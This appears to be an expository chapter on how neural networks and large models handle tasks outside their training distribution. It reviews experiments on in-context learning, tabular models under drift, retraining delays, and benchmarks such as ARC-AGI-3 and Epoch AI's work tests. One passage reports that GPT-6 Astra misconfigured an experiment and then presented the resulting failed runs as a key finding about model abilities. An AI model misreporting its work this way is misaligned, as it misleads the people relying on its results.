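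| Two tasks give the same examples | Everyone, on at least one of the two | Which other plausible rules fit the examples |
| The surroundings react | Everyone, if each prediction defeats itself | Who sees the prediction and what they gain by acting on it |
| The pattern reverses the predictions | This learner | The learner's code, and what produces the pattern |
| The outcome or input has no place in the learner | This learner | Its possible outputs and inputs, and what could occur |
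| The problem is too deep | This learner, if it answers directly | How many dependent steps the problem takes |
| Training made the task unlikely | Nobody, given enough examples | The weight that training gave to the task |
| Known parts or a known form reappear | Nobody | What the network learned, and whether the new task fits it |

Depth is the easiest to judge because it depends on the task, not on the model's training. A person can also check a prompt for ambiguity without knowing the right answer, by looking for a second sensible rule that fits all the examples. It is often clear from people's interests whether they will react to a prediction, as with spammers and spam filters.

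Unannounced changes are at the other extreme. The shop's owner could have warned the customer, but someone who knew only the shop's past opening hours could at best estimate how often such changes happen.

It is also hard to tell a slow learner from one that will never succeed. Suppose one network gives the true task a weight of 2^(−1000), another gives it zero weight, and each example provides one bit of evidence. Their predictions will be practically the same for more than 900 examples before the first network begins to improve. A trained network doesn't store these weights explicitly, so an observer has to estimate them from the training data or from tests on similar tasks. For a new combination, the observer can test more directly by trying each part separately and then checking whether the result of one part works as the input to the next.

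## Experiments on transformers given tasks from outside their training distribution

In 2023, Allan Raventós and colleagues trained transformers on linear regression problems and found that once training included more than roughly 16,000 to 33,000 different problems, the networks could also solve problems they had never seen. The new problems came from the same distribution as the old ones, so the experiment measured how many problems a network needs in training but didn't test what happens when the distribution changes.

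Later experiments have used similar methods to study task shift. The researchers generate every training task themselves, so they know exactly which new tasks lie outside the training distribution. Nobody knows this about a large language model trained on internet text.

### Learning a whole sphere of tasks from part of it

Goddard, Smith and colleagues ran a clean experiment in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025). Each task is a linear regression problem with ten coefficients. Each context contains 50 examples, and in the test the network has to predict the last answer from the examples before it.

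The squares of the ten coefficients always add to one, so each task is a point on the surface of a sphere in ten dimensions. Neighbouring points are tasks with similar answers, and opposite points are tasks whose answers always have opposite signs. The training tasks come from a cap around one pole. On a globe, a cap with an angle of 90° would be the northern hemisphere, and a cap of 120° would reach 30° south.

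Goddard and colleagues trained 12 transformers on tasks drawn from caps of 15° to 180°, with a new task in every context, and tested each one on tasks from narrow bands between one pole and the other. When the cap was narrower than about 120°, the network could solve new tasks inside the cap but did poorly outside it. When the cap was wider, the network solved tasks about equally well at every angle on the sphere. Adding noise to the answers raised the threshold to about 135°. Reducing the number of layers from ten to two or three, or the number of coefficients to three, did not change the threshold.

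The table, calculated from the geometry of the sphere, shows how much of it each cap leaves out. The last two columns are for the task at the far pole, the hardest case.

| Cap angle | Share of all tasks inside the cap (ten coefficients) | Share of all tasks inside the cap (three coefficients) | Angle from the far pole to the nearest training task | Squared error at the far pole from using that nearest task |
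|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45° | 0.7% | 15% | 135° | 3.4 |
| 90° | 50% | 50% | 90° | 2.0 |
| 120° | 94% | 75% | 60° | 1.0 |
| 135° | 99.3% | 85% | 45° | 0.6 |

The threshold is about the same with three coefficients as with ten, although a 120° cap contains 75% of all tasks in three dimensions and 94% in ten, where most of the sphere's surface lies close to its equator. The high coverage in ten dimensions therefore doesn't seem to explain the result. The tasks outside the cap also differ substantially from the training tasks. For the task at the far pole, using the nearest task in the cap is no better than answering every question with zero, which gives a squared error of 1.

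### Why an ideal learner would stay inside the cap

The ideal Bayesian learner for this training distribution gives no weight to any task outside the cap. With many examples and little noise, it settles on the cap tasks nearest to the true one, just as the insect learner whose prior stopped at 15 cm got stuck at that limit. Its error at the far pole is then close to the value in the last column of the table.

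The networks trained on wide caps had almost no error on tasks outside the cap, so they did better there than the ideal Bayesian learner. This is compatible with the proof that no forecaster beats the Bayesian one, because that proof averages over the training distribution. Training penalizes only errors inside the cap, so a network can come close to the Bayesian answer there and still depart from it elsewhere, and these networks could generalize only because they did.

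Networks trained on wide caps learned something resembling ordinary least squares, which finds the coefficients that best fit the examples, regardless of how common each task is. Without noise, least squares finds all ten coefficients exactly from ten examples, but the networks still had a small error. Networks trained on narrow caps did better than least squares when given only a few examples of a task from the cap, because training had already roughly narrowed down where on the sphere the task could be.

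It makes sense that the width of the cap matters, because the wider the cap, the less a network can reduce its training loss by learning where the cap ends. But this doesn't explain why the change comes at 120°, or why it comes at the same angle in three dimensions as in ten. Goddard and colleagues have no theory of where the threshold lies, and they leave open which prior, if any, would make a Bayesian learner generalize as their networks did.

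The number of training tasks matters as well as their variety. In a further experiment with 480 networks, Goddard and colleagues varied the width of the cap and the number of training tasks, from 4 to 2,048. Networks trained on too few tasks could solve only those tasks. With many tasks from a narrow cap, networks could solve new tasks from the same cap, and with many tasks from a wide cap, they could solve tasks anywhere on the sphere. In this experiment 2,048 tasks were enough, far fewer than Raventós and colleagues needed, so the number needed in one experiment doesn't carry over to another.

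Goddard and colleagues also tried two kinds of problem besides the linear tasks above, and found the same sort of transition in both. When the network had to sort inputs into two classes, the threshold was about 135°. When the tasks were tiny neural networks with 12 parameters, it was about 60° if all the parameters lay on one sphere and about 135° if each layer's parameters lay on a separate sphere. In each case, the new tasks still had the same form as the training tasks, and the threshold depended on how the researchers chose to measure the difference between tasks.

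### A proof for tasks that share a subspace

Suppose an insect's weight depends only on its length in half of the training species, and only on its width in the other half. Can a network trained on these species predict weight in a species where both matter?

Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, prove that a simplified transformer can solve tasks from outside its training distribution. Each training task comes from one of several subspaces, which are sets of directions such as "length only" or "width only". Tasks that combine these directions have zero probability of being drawn in training. The trained model still solves them, and with long enough contexts its only remaining error is the noise in the answers.

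The simplified transformer has one layer of linear attention, which leaves out a nonlinear step of the usual mechanism. It multiplies each input in the context by its answer and averages the results. If the inputs are independent and on the same scale, this average approaches the task's true coefficients as the number of examples grows. The model then multiplies the average by a fixed matrix learned in training. That matrix has to preserve the length coefficient for half of the training species and the width coefficient for the other half. A matrix that preserves each coefficient separately also preserves any combination of the two, so the model predicts the new species correctly even though no species in training combined them.

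An ideal Bayesian learner would do worse than the simplified transformer. Its prior contains only species where a single measurement matters, so it would keep trying to identify which one. If both measurements mattered equally, its predictions would eventually miss half of the variation in weight. The simplified transformer avoids this mistake because its one fixed matrix cannot represent a choice between the measurements.

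The same mechanism makes the model fail when weight depends on a third measurement that never mattered in training, because the matrix removes that measurement's coefficient. Kwon and colleagues prove that when new tasks lie at an angle θ to the space the training tasks span, the extra error is proportional to sin²θ. At 30° the model misses a quarter of the predictable variation, and at 90° it misses all of it, however many examples it gets. Their experiments on a multi-layer GPT-2-style transformer with standard attention followed the same pattern.

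This proof does not explain the 120° threshold. Even a 15° cap contains ten tasks in independent directions, so every task on the sphere is a combination of training tasks. By the reasoning above, the simplified transformer should be able to learn the whole sphere from the narrowest cap, but the ten-layer networks could not. A likely reason is that tasks from a narrow cap all point in roughly the same direction, and a more powerful network can use this to improve its predictions in training but then fails elsewhere on the sphere. Kwon and colleagues' training tasks have no such shared direction, since every task in their set-up is as likely as its opposite.

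Sharing a subspace is also not enough when the inputs change instead of the tasks. Deng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Theory on Attention Dynamics for Out-of-Distribution In-Context Learning*, study a one-layer transformer that answers a question by finding the examples in the context that have the same input. The training inputs come from a fixed list of vectors. The new tasks draw their coefficients from the same distribution as before but their inputs from a new list. If the new vectors are at right angles to all the old ones, the model cannot tell the new vectors apart. It spreads its attention evenly over the examples and does no better than guessing, even though the correct answer is in the context. The same can happen with a new vector that is a combination of old ones. Deng and colleagues show that the model becomes less able to recognize an input as the input gets closer to the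 average direction of the training inputs.

### Training on more extreme tasks

A designer who expects unusual tasks could include more of them in training by using a distribution with heavier tails than the normal distribution, so that extreme values are less rare. In the original insect region, a Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom and the same average and standard deviation would raise the share of species averaging more than 40 cm from about one in 10²³ to about one in 5,000.

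Azizian and Hasan (2026), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, find that heavy tails make it easier to identify the right task from the examples after a task shift, but make training less reliable when data are limited. In the insect example, this may be because what the network learns about long insects would depend on luck. Species of more than 40 cm would now make a real difference to the average error, yet a training set of 1,000 species would probably contain none, and another of the same size might contain two.

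The theory covers sequences where each observation depends on earlier ones, as in text. Azizian and Hasan tested it on simulated random processes, such as one that keeps drifting back towards an average, whose average and speed of return define the task. They report that the experiments support the trade-off. So heavy tails help most where a designer can generate plenty of tasks, and less where tasks are scarce and have to be collected.

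### Functions of a different kind

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?*, trained three transformers from scratch on functions of 20 inputs. One was trained on linear functions, one on quadratic functions (which square each input before weighting it), and one on functions computed by small neural networks. They then tested each transformer on all three kinds of function.

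Each transformer's error was close to zero on new functions of the kind it was trained on. On other kinds, its error approached that of a function of the training kind fitted to the examples in the context. For instance, when given examples of a quadratic function, the transformer trained on linear functions approximated the best linear fit.

Fitting a straight line through zero can fail badly. If the answer is the square of the input, then 2 and −2 both have the answer 4, and tilting the line toward one of these points moves it away from the other. When positive and negative inputs are equally common, the best such line is flat and predicts zero for every input, so more examples only bring the fitted line closer to flat.

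The pattern of errors supports this interpretation. On unfamiliar functions, the transformers trained on linear and quadratic functions did especially badly when given exactly 20 examples in context. Ordinary linear regression has the same weakness when it has as many examples as coefficients. It can then fit every example exactly, but if the true function is not linear, this may require very large coefficients, which make the next prediction very inaccurate.

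Training on more tasks of the same kind did not improve performance on other kinds. Wang and colleagues trained models on up to a million linear functions, far more than Raventós and colleagues' threshold, and none of the models learned to handle quadratic functions or neural networks.

Training on more kinds of function helped, within limits. A transformer trained on all three kinds was tested on four new ones, including square roots and cubes, and did about as well as the best of the three transformers trained on a single kind. It apparently used whichever familiar kind best fitted the examples. For mixtures of linear tasks, Wang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the ideal predictor shifts weight towards training tasks that fit the examples well and have similar inputs.

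Language models can classify sentences with made-up labels such as "foo" and "bar", which is often cited as evidence that they can learn new tasks from a prompt. Another experiment tested an artificial version of this task, in which the network had to work out a number from the input and then find the label that the context attached to that number. Networks trained on a wide enough variety of labels could use labels they had never seen. But when the number came from a quadratic function instead of a linear one, more variety didn't help, even though the correct label usually appeared in the context. Looking up a new label is therefore a weaker ability than learning a new rule.

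### Remainders beyond the training range

Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025) found a failure that is harder to explain, because the new tasks had the same form as the old ones. In *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*, they meta-trained 430 networks of four types: plain fully connected networks, convolutional networks (designed for images), recurrent networks and transformers. Meta-training gave each network starting weights and step sizes that let it learn a new task with a single weight update, rather than in context.

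In one experiment, networks had to give the remainder when a number from 0 to 99 is divided by some modulus. With a modulus of 7, for example, the answer for 16 is 2. The networks had to infer the rule from examples with slightly noisy answers. When they were trained on odd moduli up to 39 and tested on even ones up to 40, their average squared error on the even moduli was between 0.8 and 2.5. Most networks had a lower error on the odd moduli, but their predictions for the even ones were still fairly accurate.

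Every type of network failed when training used moduli from 1 to 20 and the test used 21 to 40. The table gives average squared errors for networks that received the numbers as images. Each network was given 100 examples, one for every possible input, with a noisy version of each answer. The last column is for networks of the same type that took one update from random starting weights.

| Type of network | Moduli 1–20, meta-trained | Moduli 21–40, meta-trained | Moduli 21–40, random start |
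|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.09 | 54 | 45 |
| Convolutional | 0.13 | 55 | 43 |
| Recurrent | 0.04 | 92 | 51 |
| Transformer | 0.16 | 84 | 48 |

The meta-trained recurrent network and transformer did worse than always answering with the average remainder for the modulus, which would give an error of roughly 80. All four types of network were excellent at the moduli used in meta-training, but on the new ones they did worse than networks with random starting weights. Bencomo and colleagues plotted the predictions of a recurrent network and found that it was fitting curves resembling those of the training moduli, although the examples clearly indicated a different curve.

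A single update is a severe restriction, and a network that reads examples in its context might perform better. The experiment still shows that the failure doesn't come from one design.

The type of network mattered more when the shift was milder. In another experiment, the networks learned to recognize characters from unfamiliar alphabets after five examples of each character. When the training set was cut from all 30 alphabets to 12 ancient ones, accuracy fell from 95% to 90% for convolutional networks and from 90% to 55% for transformers. Yet both types did about as well with only five European alphabets as with all 30. They did better with these five than with the 12 ancient ones, despite having fewer training tasks.

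### Agents in worlds with unfamiliar rules

Agents face a harder problem because they must act to find out what the task is. Pappalardo (2026), in *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration*, trained agents in small grid worlds divided into four or six rooms. Each world has a goal. The harder versions also have rules about what happens when objects meet, and the agent must trigger some of these rules before it can reach the goal. The agent sees only nearby squares and isn't told the goal or the rules. A generator produced two collections of a million combinations of goals, rules and starting objects, and Pappalardo kept 100,000 from each for testing.

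During training, a second network explored each world and proposed situations that would be hard for the agent to bring about. The agent practised those that were neither too easy nor impossible, making many attempts at each and learning from earlier attempts in context. It received no rewards from the worlds themselves.

In the test worlds, the agent's average reward rose by up to a factor of three over 30 attempts. In 20 attempts, it reached more than twice as many goals as an agent that moved at random. But in two of the three sets of worlds, it earned no reward on 60% of the tasks.

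Unfamiliar rules only partly explain these failures. Pappalardo also trained agents directly on 2,048 of the test worlds for up to a billion steps. No method solved 80% of the tasks in the harder worlds, so many of those tasks are difficult even when the rules are familiar. The test rules also came from the same generator as the training rules, so they were mostly new combinations rather than new kinds of rule.

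A further test used worlds with different layouts. After 20 attempts, the agent averaged a reward of 0.75 on a task that involves unlocking a door, where random movement earned 0.03. In a large empty room with a random starting position, it earned 0.17, hardly more than the 0.15 earned by random movement. These results depended heavily on the goals it had practised. This agent had trained to produce a given number of each object. Another version, trained to reproduce an exact arrangement of the grid, earned only 0.02 on the door task but 0.47 in the empty room.

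In *GREMLIN*, Gaspard (2026) trained a learning rule, which tells an agent how to update its weights, on 16 games made from random neural networks. On four new games from the same generator, agents using the rule covered 96% of the distance between random play and DQN, a standard human-designed algorithm. On six human-designed games, including Breakout and Space Invaders, they covered between 19% and 65% of the distance between the untrained rule and DQN. The rule was trained only once, on a small budget, so longer training might improve these results. The learned rule still helped on every game, including those that had little in common with its training games.

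*A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that agents that learn in context generalize better outside their training distribution with larger networks, longer training and more diverse experience.

### Why the same network can succeed and fail

Wang and colleagues say that their results refute those of Raventós and colleagues, but the two experiments tested different changes. A network that has learned something like least squares can solve every linear task, including those on the far side of the sphere, but it will fit a straight line to a quadratic function. The same network could therefore succeed on Goddard and colleagues' test and fail on Wang and colleagues', because it would have learned the whole linear family from part of it and nothing about any other family.

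Networks cannot always handle new tasks of the same form as the old ones. Dividing by 30 has the same form as dividing by 15, and anyone who understood the rule for remainders could do both, but the networks had evidently learned a set of familiar curves instead. Whether a new task lies between the old ones does not fully explain the results either. The networks handled the even moduli, which do lie between the old ones, but networks trained on caps slightly wider than 120° also solved the task at the far pole of the sphere, which is not an average of any tasks in a 120° cap.

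The method the network has learned determines the outcome. The researchers could identify that method only by testing the network on tasks from outside the training distribution, as with the two insect networks that did equally well in training.

Premise 1 of the relocation argument is right about what training guarantees, but a network does not necessarily fail outside its training distribution. Networks trained on a wide cap solved tasks that had zero probability in training. This weakens the relocation argument, because some networks do not need the task distribution to stay exactly the same.

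But none of these studies offers a way to calculate where a network's competence ends on realistic tasks, which anyone deciding whether to rely on it would need to know. Even for linear tasks, the proof about shared subspaces gives the wrong answer for narrow caps, and Goddard and colleagues found the 120° threshold by training a series of networks. They add that two linear tasks can be compared by the angle between them, but that it is unclear how to measure similarity between more general tasks.

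## Broad training data, weight updates and retraining in large models

Goddard and colleagues trained transformers on one kind of problem at a time and then kept their weights fixed. Large models' training data, by contrast, cover almost every subject people write about, so these models are less likely to meet an unfamiliar task. Some systems also keep changing their weights during use, and developers regularly replace models with newly trained versions, which makes a model less likely to stay unprepared for an unfamiliar task.

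### Training on text about almost everything

Binz and colleagues describe large language models as meta-learned models whose data distribution "amounts to the whole internet". A language model is trained to predict the next piece of text, using the same objective as the insect network, so they conclude that "all the same principles apply". In principle, the model approximates Bayesian prediction, with everything people have put online as its prior.

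This breadth greatly enlarges the range of tasks that the training distribution covers. Suppose a parliament changes a tax rate after a model's training text ends. A user who asks the model for the rate will get the old one. But if the user pastes the new law into the prompt, the model can apply it as an ordinary reading task, because it trained on many laws and many calculations based on them. This still requires the words of the law to mean what they meant in the training text, but that is a much weaker assumption than assuming that the tax rate stays constant.

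However, a model can learn about a change from text only after somebody has noticed it and written it down. In the first week of the 2009 outbreak, a model trained on accounts of the 1918 pandemic could have indicated that flu can arrive in spring, but not how the 2009 season would go. More documents with the same cutoff date would not have helped, because they too would have predated the outbreak.

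Breadth also doesn't guarantee in-context learning. Binz and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Chan and colleagues, in which transformers developed this ability only when the training data had certain statistical properties. Recurrent networks trained on the same kind of data stored what they learned in their weights instead.

### Training on simulated change

Designers can also include change in the training data. The clearest example comes from tabular foundation models, which are transformers that read a table of labelled examples and predict the labels of new rows without updating their weights. One such model, TabPFN, was trained on millions of artificial tables. *Drift-Resilient TabPFN* (Helli, Schnurr and colleagues, 2024) changed how these tables are made.

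Each table comes from a random causal model, in which every variable depends on certain others, plus noise. Some variables become columns and one becomes the label. In the original method, the strength of each connection between variables is the same for the whole table. Helli and colleagues divide the table into periods and let the strengths of a few connections change from one period to the next. A second random causal model takes the period's number and outputs those strengths, so the changes can be gradual, irregular or linked to each other. The transformer receives labelled rows from the earlier periods and learns to predict labels in later ones. It trained on about 31 million tables.

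This network has learned at the second level of the regress, since it has a prior over how rules change. Helli and colleagues tested it on eight toy problems and ten real datasets. It had no labels from the later periods, so it had to extrapolate. The table compares it with the strongest competing model on each measure. ROC AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. Calibration error measures how far a model's confidence is from how often it is right.

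| Results on later periods | Toy problems, best rival | Toy problems, drift-trained | Real data, best rival | Real data, drift-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.665 | 0.754 | 0.712 | 0.736 |
| ROC AUC | 0.749 | 0.844 | 0.820 | 0.822 |
| Calibration error (lower is better) | 0.164 | 0.126 | 0.083 | 0.062 |

The gains are large on the toy problems, though accuracy there still fell from 96% on new rows from the training periods to 75% on later ones. The gains are much smaller on real data, where the 0.002 increase in ROC AUC is well within the margin of error of about 0.01. The better calibration is still useful, because the model's confidence falls as its predictions get less reliable, which can warn users.

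Helli and colleagues give two reasons for the difference. The toy problems changed more on average, which left more room for improvement, and real changes are often more complex and harder to extrapolate. They also state that their simulated changes do not reproduce the dynamics of many real datasets.

Expecting the wrong kind of change can be worse than expecting none. Suppose a café's customers order soup when the temperature is below a threshold, which falls over four years from 14 to 13, 12 and 11 degrees. One forecaster extends the trend and predicts 10 for the fifth year, another repeats last year's 11, and a third uses the average, 12.5. If the trend continues, their errors are 0, 1 and 2.5 degrees. If a new cook's recipe returns the threshold to 14, their errors are 4, 3 and 1.5 degrees, so the forecaster who had learned to expect a trend does worst. Premise 3 applies here because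 training on drift helps only if the real drift resembles the simulated drift.

Drift training matters less when fresh labels keep arriving. In *Rethinking Tabular Foundation Models On Data Streams*, Verma, Nowak-Assis and colleagues (2026) tested models on nine data streams, five real and four simulated, where the correct label arrives after each prediction. The tabular models kept only recent examples in their input. Drift training raised TabPFN's average accuracy from 80.5% to 83.8%. But TabICL v2, a newer model of almost the same size without drift training, reached 86.0%. The newer model's general improvements therefore raised accuracy more than drift training did.

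Unfamiliar data can also come from groups that were absent from training, such as a new hospital or country. *Beyond IID* (2026) compares 11 models on 142 datasets and separates predictions for new groups from predictions for later dates. With up to 100,000 training rows, tabular foundation models remained competitive on later dates but fell behind older methods, such as ensembles of decision trees, on new groups. The prediction problem often stays much the same at a later date, whereas a new hospital may have different patients and record their data differently.

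### Changing the weights during use

In test-time training, a model adjusts its weights on the given examples before it answers, and usually discards the adjustment afterwards. In continual learning, it keeps the changes and builds on them. Either method can in principle let a network do things it could not do in context with frozen weights. For instance, the network that fitted straight lines to quadratic functions could learn to fit curves.

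The rule for changing the weights stays fixed, however, and it contains assumptions about how the world changes. Suppose a bakery updates its forecast of daily demand by moving it a fraction η of the way towards each day's sales. This is gradient descent with a single weight. If sales vary randomly around typical demand with variance r, and typical demand itself takes a random step with variance q each day, then in the long run

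average squared error = (q + η²r) ÷ (η(2 − η))

The table gives the square root of this figure, which is the typical error in loaves, when sales vary around typical demand with a standard deviation of 10 loaves.

| Typical daily change in demand | Small updates (η = 0.1) | Large updates (η = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 loaf | 3.2 | 5.9 |
| 10 loaves | 23.1 | 12.9 |

Small updates are better when demand changes slowly, because they average out the noise, and large updates are better when demand changes quickly. The bakery could learn the right fraction from its own sales or from other bakeries, but it would then rely on the pace of change staying similar. The same choice arises in updating a network with billions of weights, where training on today's data could also overwrite something the network will need next month.

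A frozen network with recent examples in its input can follow a changing data stream better than established methods designed for the purpose. Verma and colleagues compared tabular foundation models used this way with learners that update their own parameters after each example, mostly ensembles of decision trees. The best of these learners averaged 81% accuracy, against 86% for TabICL v2 and 87% for Google's TabFM. The comparison doesn't show how a large neural network would do if it updated its weights after each example.

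One of the streams compares complex learners with a simple rule, much as Google Flu Trends was compared with the recency heuristic. The task is to predict, every half hour, whether the price of electricity in New South Wales is above or below its recent average. Prices tend to stay on the same side for a while, so repeating the last answer does well, and some of the complex learners that update themselves did worse. TabICL and TabFM did much better than this rule. Across all nine streams, repeating the last answer was right only 41% of the time.

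Large language models have only recently begun to learn much from their own experience. In July 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced EBR-bench, a test in which a model repeatedly plays Earthborne Rangers, a complex board game. At the time, Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, saw little evidence that models improved with practice. Ou later reported, in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 improved substantially over ten games. This is progress in learning during use, whether or not the models' weights change. But practice helps here because the game's rules stay the same, so lessons from the first game still apply in the tenth.

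### Retraining by developers

When a model fails at something new, its developers can collect examples and train another version. The developers have then done the adapting, and the new model may be no better at coping with change than the old one. Retraining can still work very well. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that within six months the best models went from struggling to beat the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its base difficulty.

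But developers have to notice the problem, and they tend to notice what somebody measures. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) point out in *We tried to automate Epoch* that companies sometimes train models to do well on a particular benchmark. Developers also have to know what to change. Google's engineers retrained their flu model after swine flu, and the new version went wrong in a different way.

Retraining also takes time, during which the old version stays in use. Verma and colleagues measured how much such a delay can hurt performance, although they delayed updates to the examples in a model's input, not to its weights. They gave TabICL v2 new examples either after every prediction or only once every 100 or 1,000 predictions.

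| Stream | New examples every time | Every 100 predictions | Every 1,000 predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will it rain today? (one weather station) | 81.8% | 81.4% | 80.8% |
| Which household does this electricity meter belong to? | 90.6% | 87.5% | 71.0% |
| Simulated loan applications, with a rule that changes three times | 93.5% | 93.2% | 91.7% |
| Simulated data, with three rules in rotation | 76.7% | 76.4% | 73.7% |

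The longest delay lowered accuracy by one percentage point on the weather data and by almost 20 on the meter data. A schedule that suits one problem can therefore be much too slow for another. A developer who retrains every six months assumes that little of importance will change in between, just as the bakery assumes a pace of change when it chooses η.

### Games with rules the player has to discover

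The ARC Prize Foundation built its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark to be unfamiliar. It consists of 135 small turn-based games with no instructions, some of which are not public. A player has to find out by experiment what each action does and what the goal is. According to the blog post *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18% soon after the benchmark's release in March 2026.

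ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a very different result for a later model, GPT-6 Astra, which scored 62.7% on the standard set-up, where a model carries forward only the notes it writes. It scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own software, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and compresses long conversations. Even with reasoning turned off, this software raised the score from 35.2% to 96.7%. Many of the failures on the standard set-up therefore came from information lost between turns, not from the novelty of the games.

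The model also learned quickly. ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games and recorded the median number of actions for each level. With OpenAI's software, Astra needed fewer actions than the median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions than models even after models could finish the games.

In a separate test, Astra could also write and run its own programs. In a maze game with guards and moving patrols, it wrote a program to find routes, then added rules for combat and the patrols. Another program compared its predictions with what happened on the screen. A player would need this kind of check to detect a changed rule.

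The games do not test that ability directly, though. Their rules are new to the player, but ARC Prize describes them as deterministic and closed-ended, so what a player learns about a button stays true. These results are strong evidence that a model can handle tasks it has not already seen, and they show how much of an unfamiliar environment a large model can work out from a few actions. A game in which a button reversed its effect without warning halfway through a level would test whether the model also notices when its conclusions no longer hold.

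### New proofs under old rules

Mathematics is an even clearer case of a new problem under old rules. A model that proves a conjecture nobody has proved before cannot be repeating a solution from its training text.

But the rules for a valid step in a proof don't change, so an argument that was valid when the training text was written is still valid afterwards. Anyone can therefore check a new proof without waiting to see what happens. Mathematicians can also write a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

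With such checks, failed attempts do little harm. Suppose each attempt at a proof has a 1% chance of success. If a computer can recognize a correct proof, 500 independent attempts have a 99.3% chance of producing at least one. Without a check, someone would have to pick one of the 500 blindly and would be right only 1% of the time. A flu forecaster has to choose this way, because nobody can check a forecast for next week until next week, when it is too late to choose another.

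A new proof is good evidence that a model can go beyond its examples, but it provides hardly any evidence of how well the model performs when the rules change, because even difficult mathematics is, in Gigerenzer's terms, about as stable as a problem can be.

### Research work without a fixed standard

Epoch AI tested models on its own work, and the results bear on the other sense of "stable", in which a problem is well defined. In October 2026, its researchers gave six models 11 tasks, such as designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles. They graded the results by the standards they apply to employees, so a score of 100% would mean a model could take over the task. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones that require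 judgment. For example, the models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments.

Epoch AI would have rejected each of these results, or asked for changes, if an employee had submitted it. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that in a later round none of six models met this standard, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores.

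GPT-6 Astra, which learned unfamiliar games faster than most people, made a basic error in one of the October tasks. While running a small experiment on other models, it set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

Nothing in the world changed during this experiment, so it is not a case of a changed rule. But the mistake is relevant to such cases, because an unexpected result can come from a change in the world, chance, or an error in the experiment's setup. In a game, one more action often shows which cause is responsible, but in research somebody first has to suspect that the cause is in doubt.

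These results fit the part of the stable-world principle that concerns well-defined problems, since the models were weakest on tasks that didn't specify what a good answer looks like. They don't show that simple heuristics would have done better, because Epoch AI compared the models with its staff rather than with simple heuristics. The models' limits can also change quickly. Hong and colleagues removed one chart-making task from their October test because Fable 5.1 could already do it acceptably most of the time, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step.

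### Predictions about events after the training data end

Forecasting real events after a model's cutoff seems to be a more direct test because the answers can't be in the training text, but a model can score well without foreseeing any change if most answers stay the same. Suppose a test asks 100 questions about whether some law, leader or price limit will still be in place in three months, and 95 of them will be. A forecaster who gives each a 95% chance of staying has an average squared error of 0.0475, compared with 0.25 for one who always says 50%. On the five questions where something did change, the first forecaster's squared error is 0.90.

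Scoring only those five questions would also be unfair, because it would favour a forecaster who always predicts change. A more informative test is whether the forecaster gave change a higher probability in the five cases where it happened than in the other 95. A language model or a person can have a high average score without passing this test.

Verma and colleagues' experiment with simulated loan applications comes closest to a clean test of changed rules. One of ten formulas assigns each applicant to a class based on details such as salary, age and loan size. The formula changes without warning after 7,500, 15,000 and 22,500 applications. The applicants look the same as before, so the change can't be detected from the inputs alone.

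All the tabular foundation models recovered quickly after the first change. Several of the self-updating learners had not regained even the lowest accuracy level in the comparison by the second change. In a later part of the stream, though, two of them overtook TabFM.

TabFM and TabICL v2 had no special training for such changes. They recovered because the designers limited their input to the most recent examples. Once the examples from before the change had dropped out, the input was an ordinary table with a single rule, so the problem was stable again. This also helps to explain why a longer memory wasn't always better. TabICL v2 was right 93.8% of the time when it kept 500 examples and 93.5% when it kept 1,000.

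The method assumes that each rule lasts much longer than the memory takes to fill. With 7,500 applications per rule and a memory of 500, the input still contains outdated examples about 7% of the time. If the rule changed every 300 applications, the input would always contain some. The method also needs correct labels soon after each prediction. When Verma and colleagues delayed the labels, accuracy fell for all types of learner, though TabFM still had the highest average. A bank that learns only after two years whether a borrower has repaid would keep using the old rule for at least that long.
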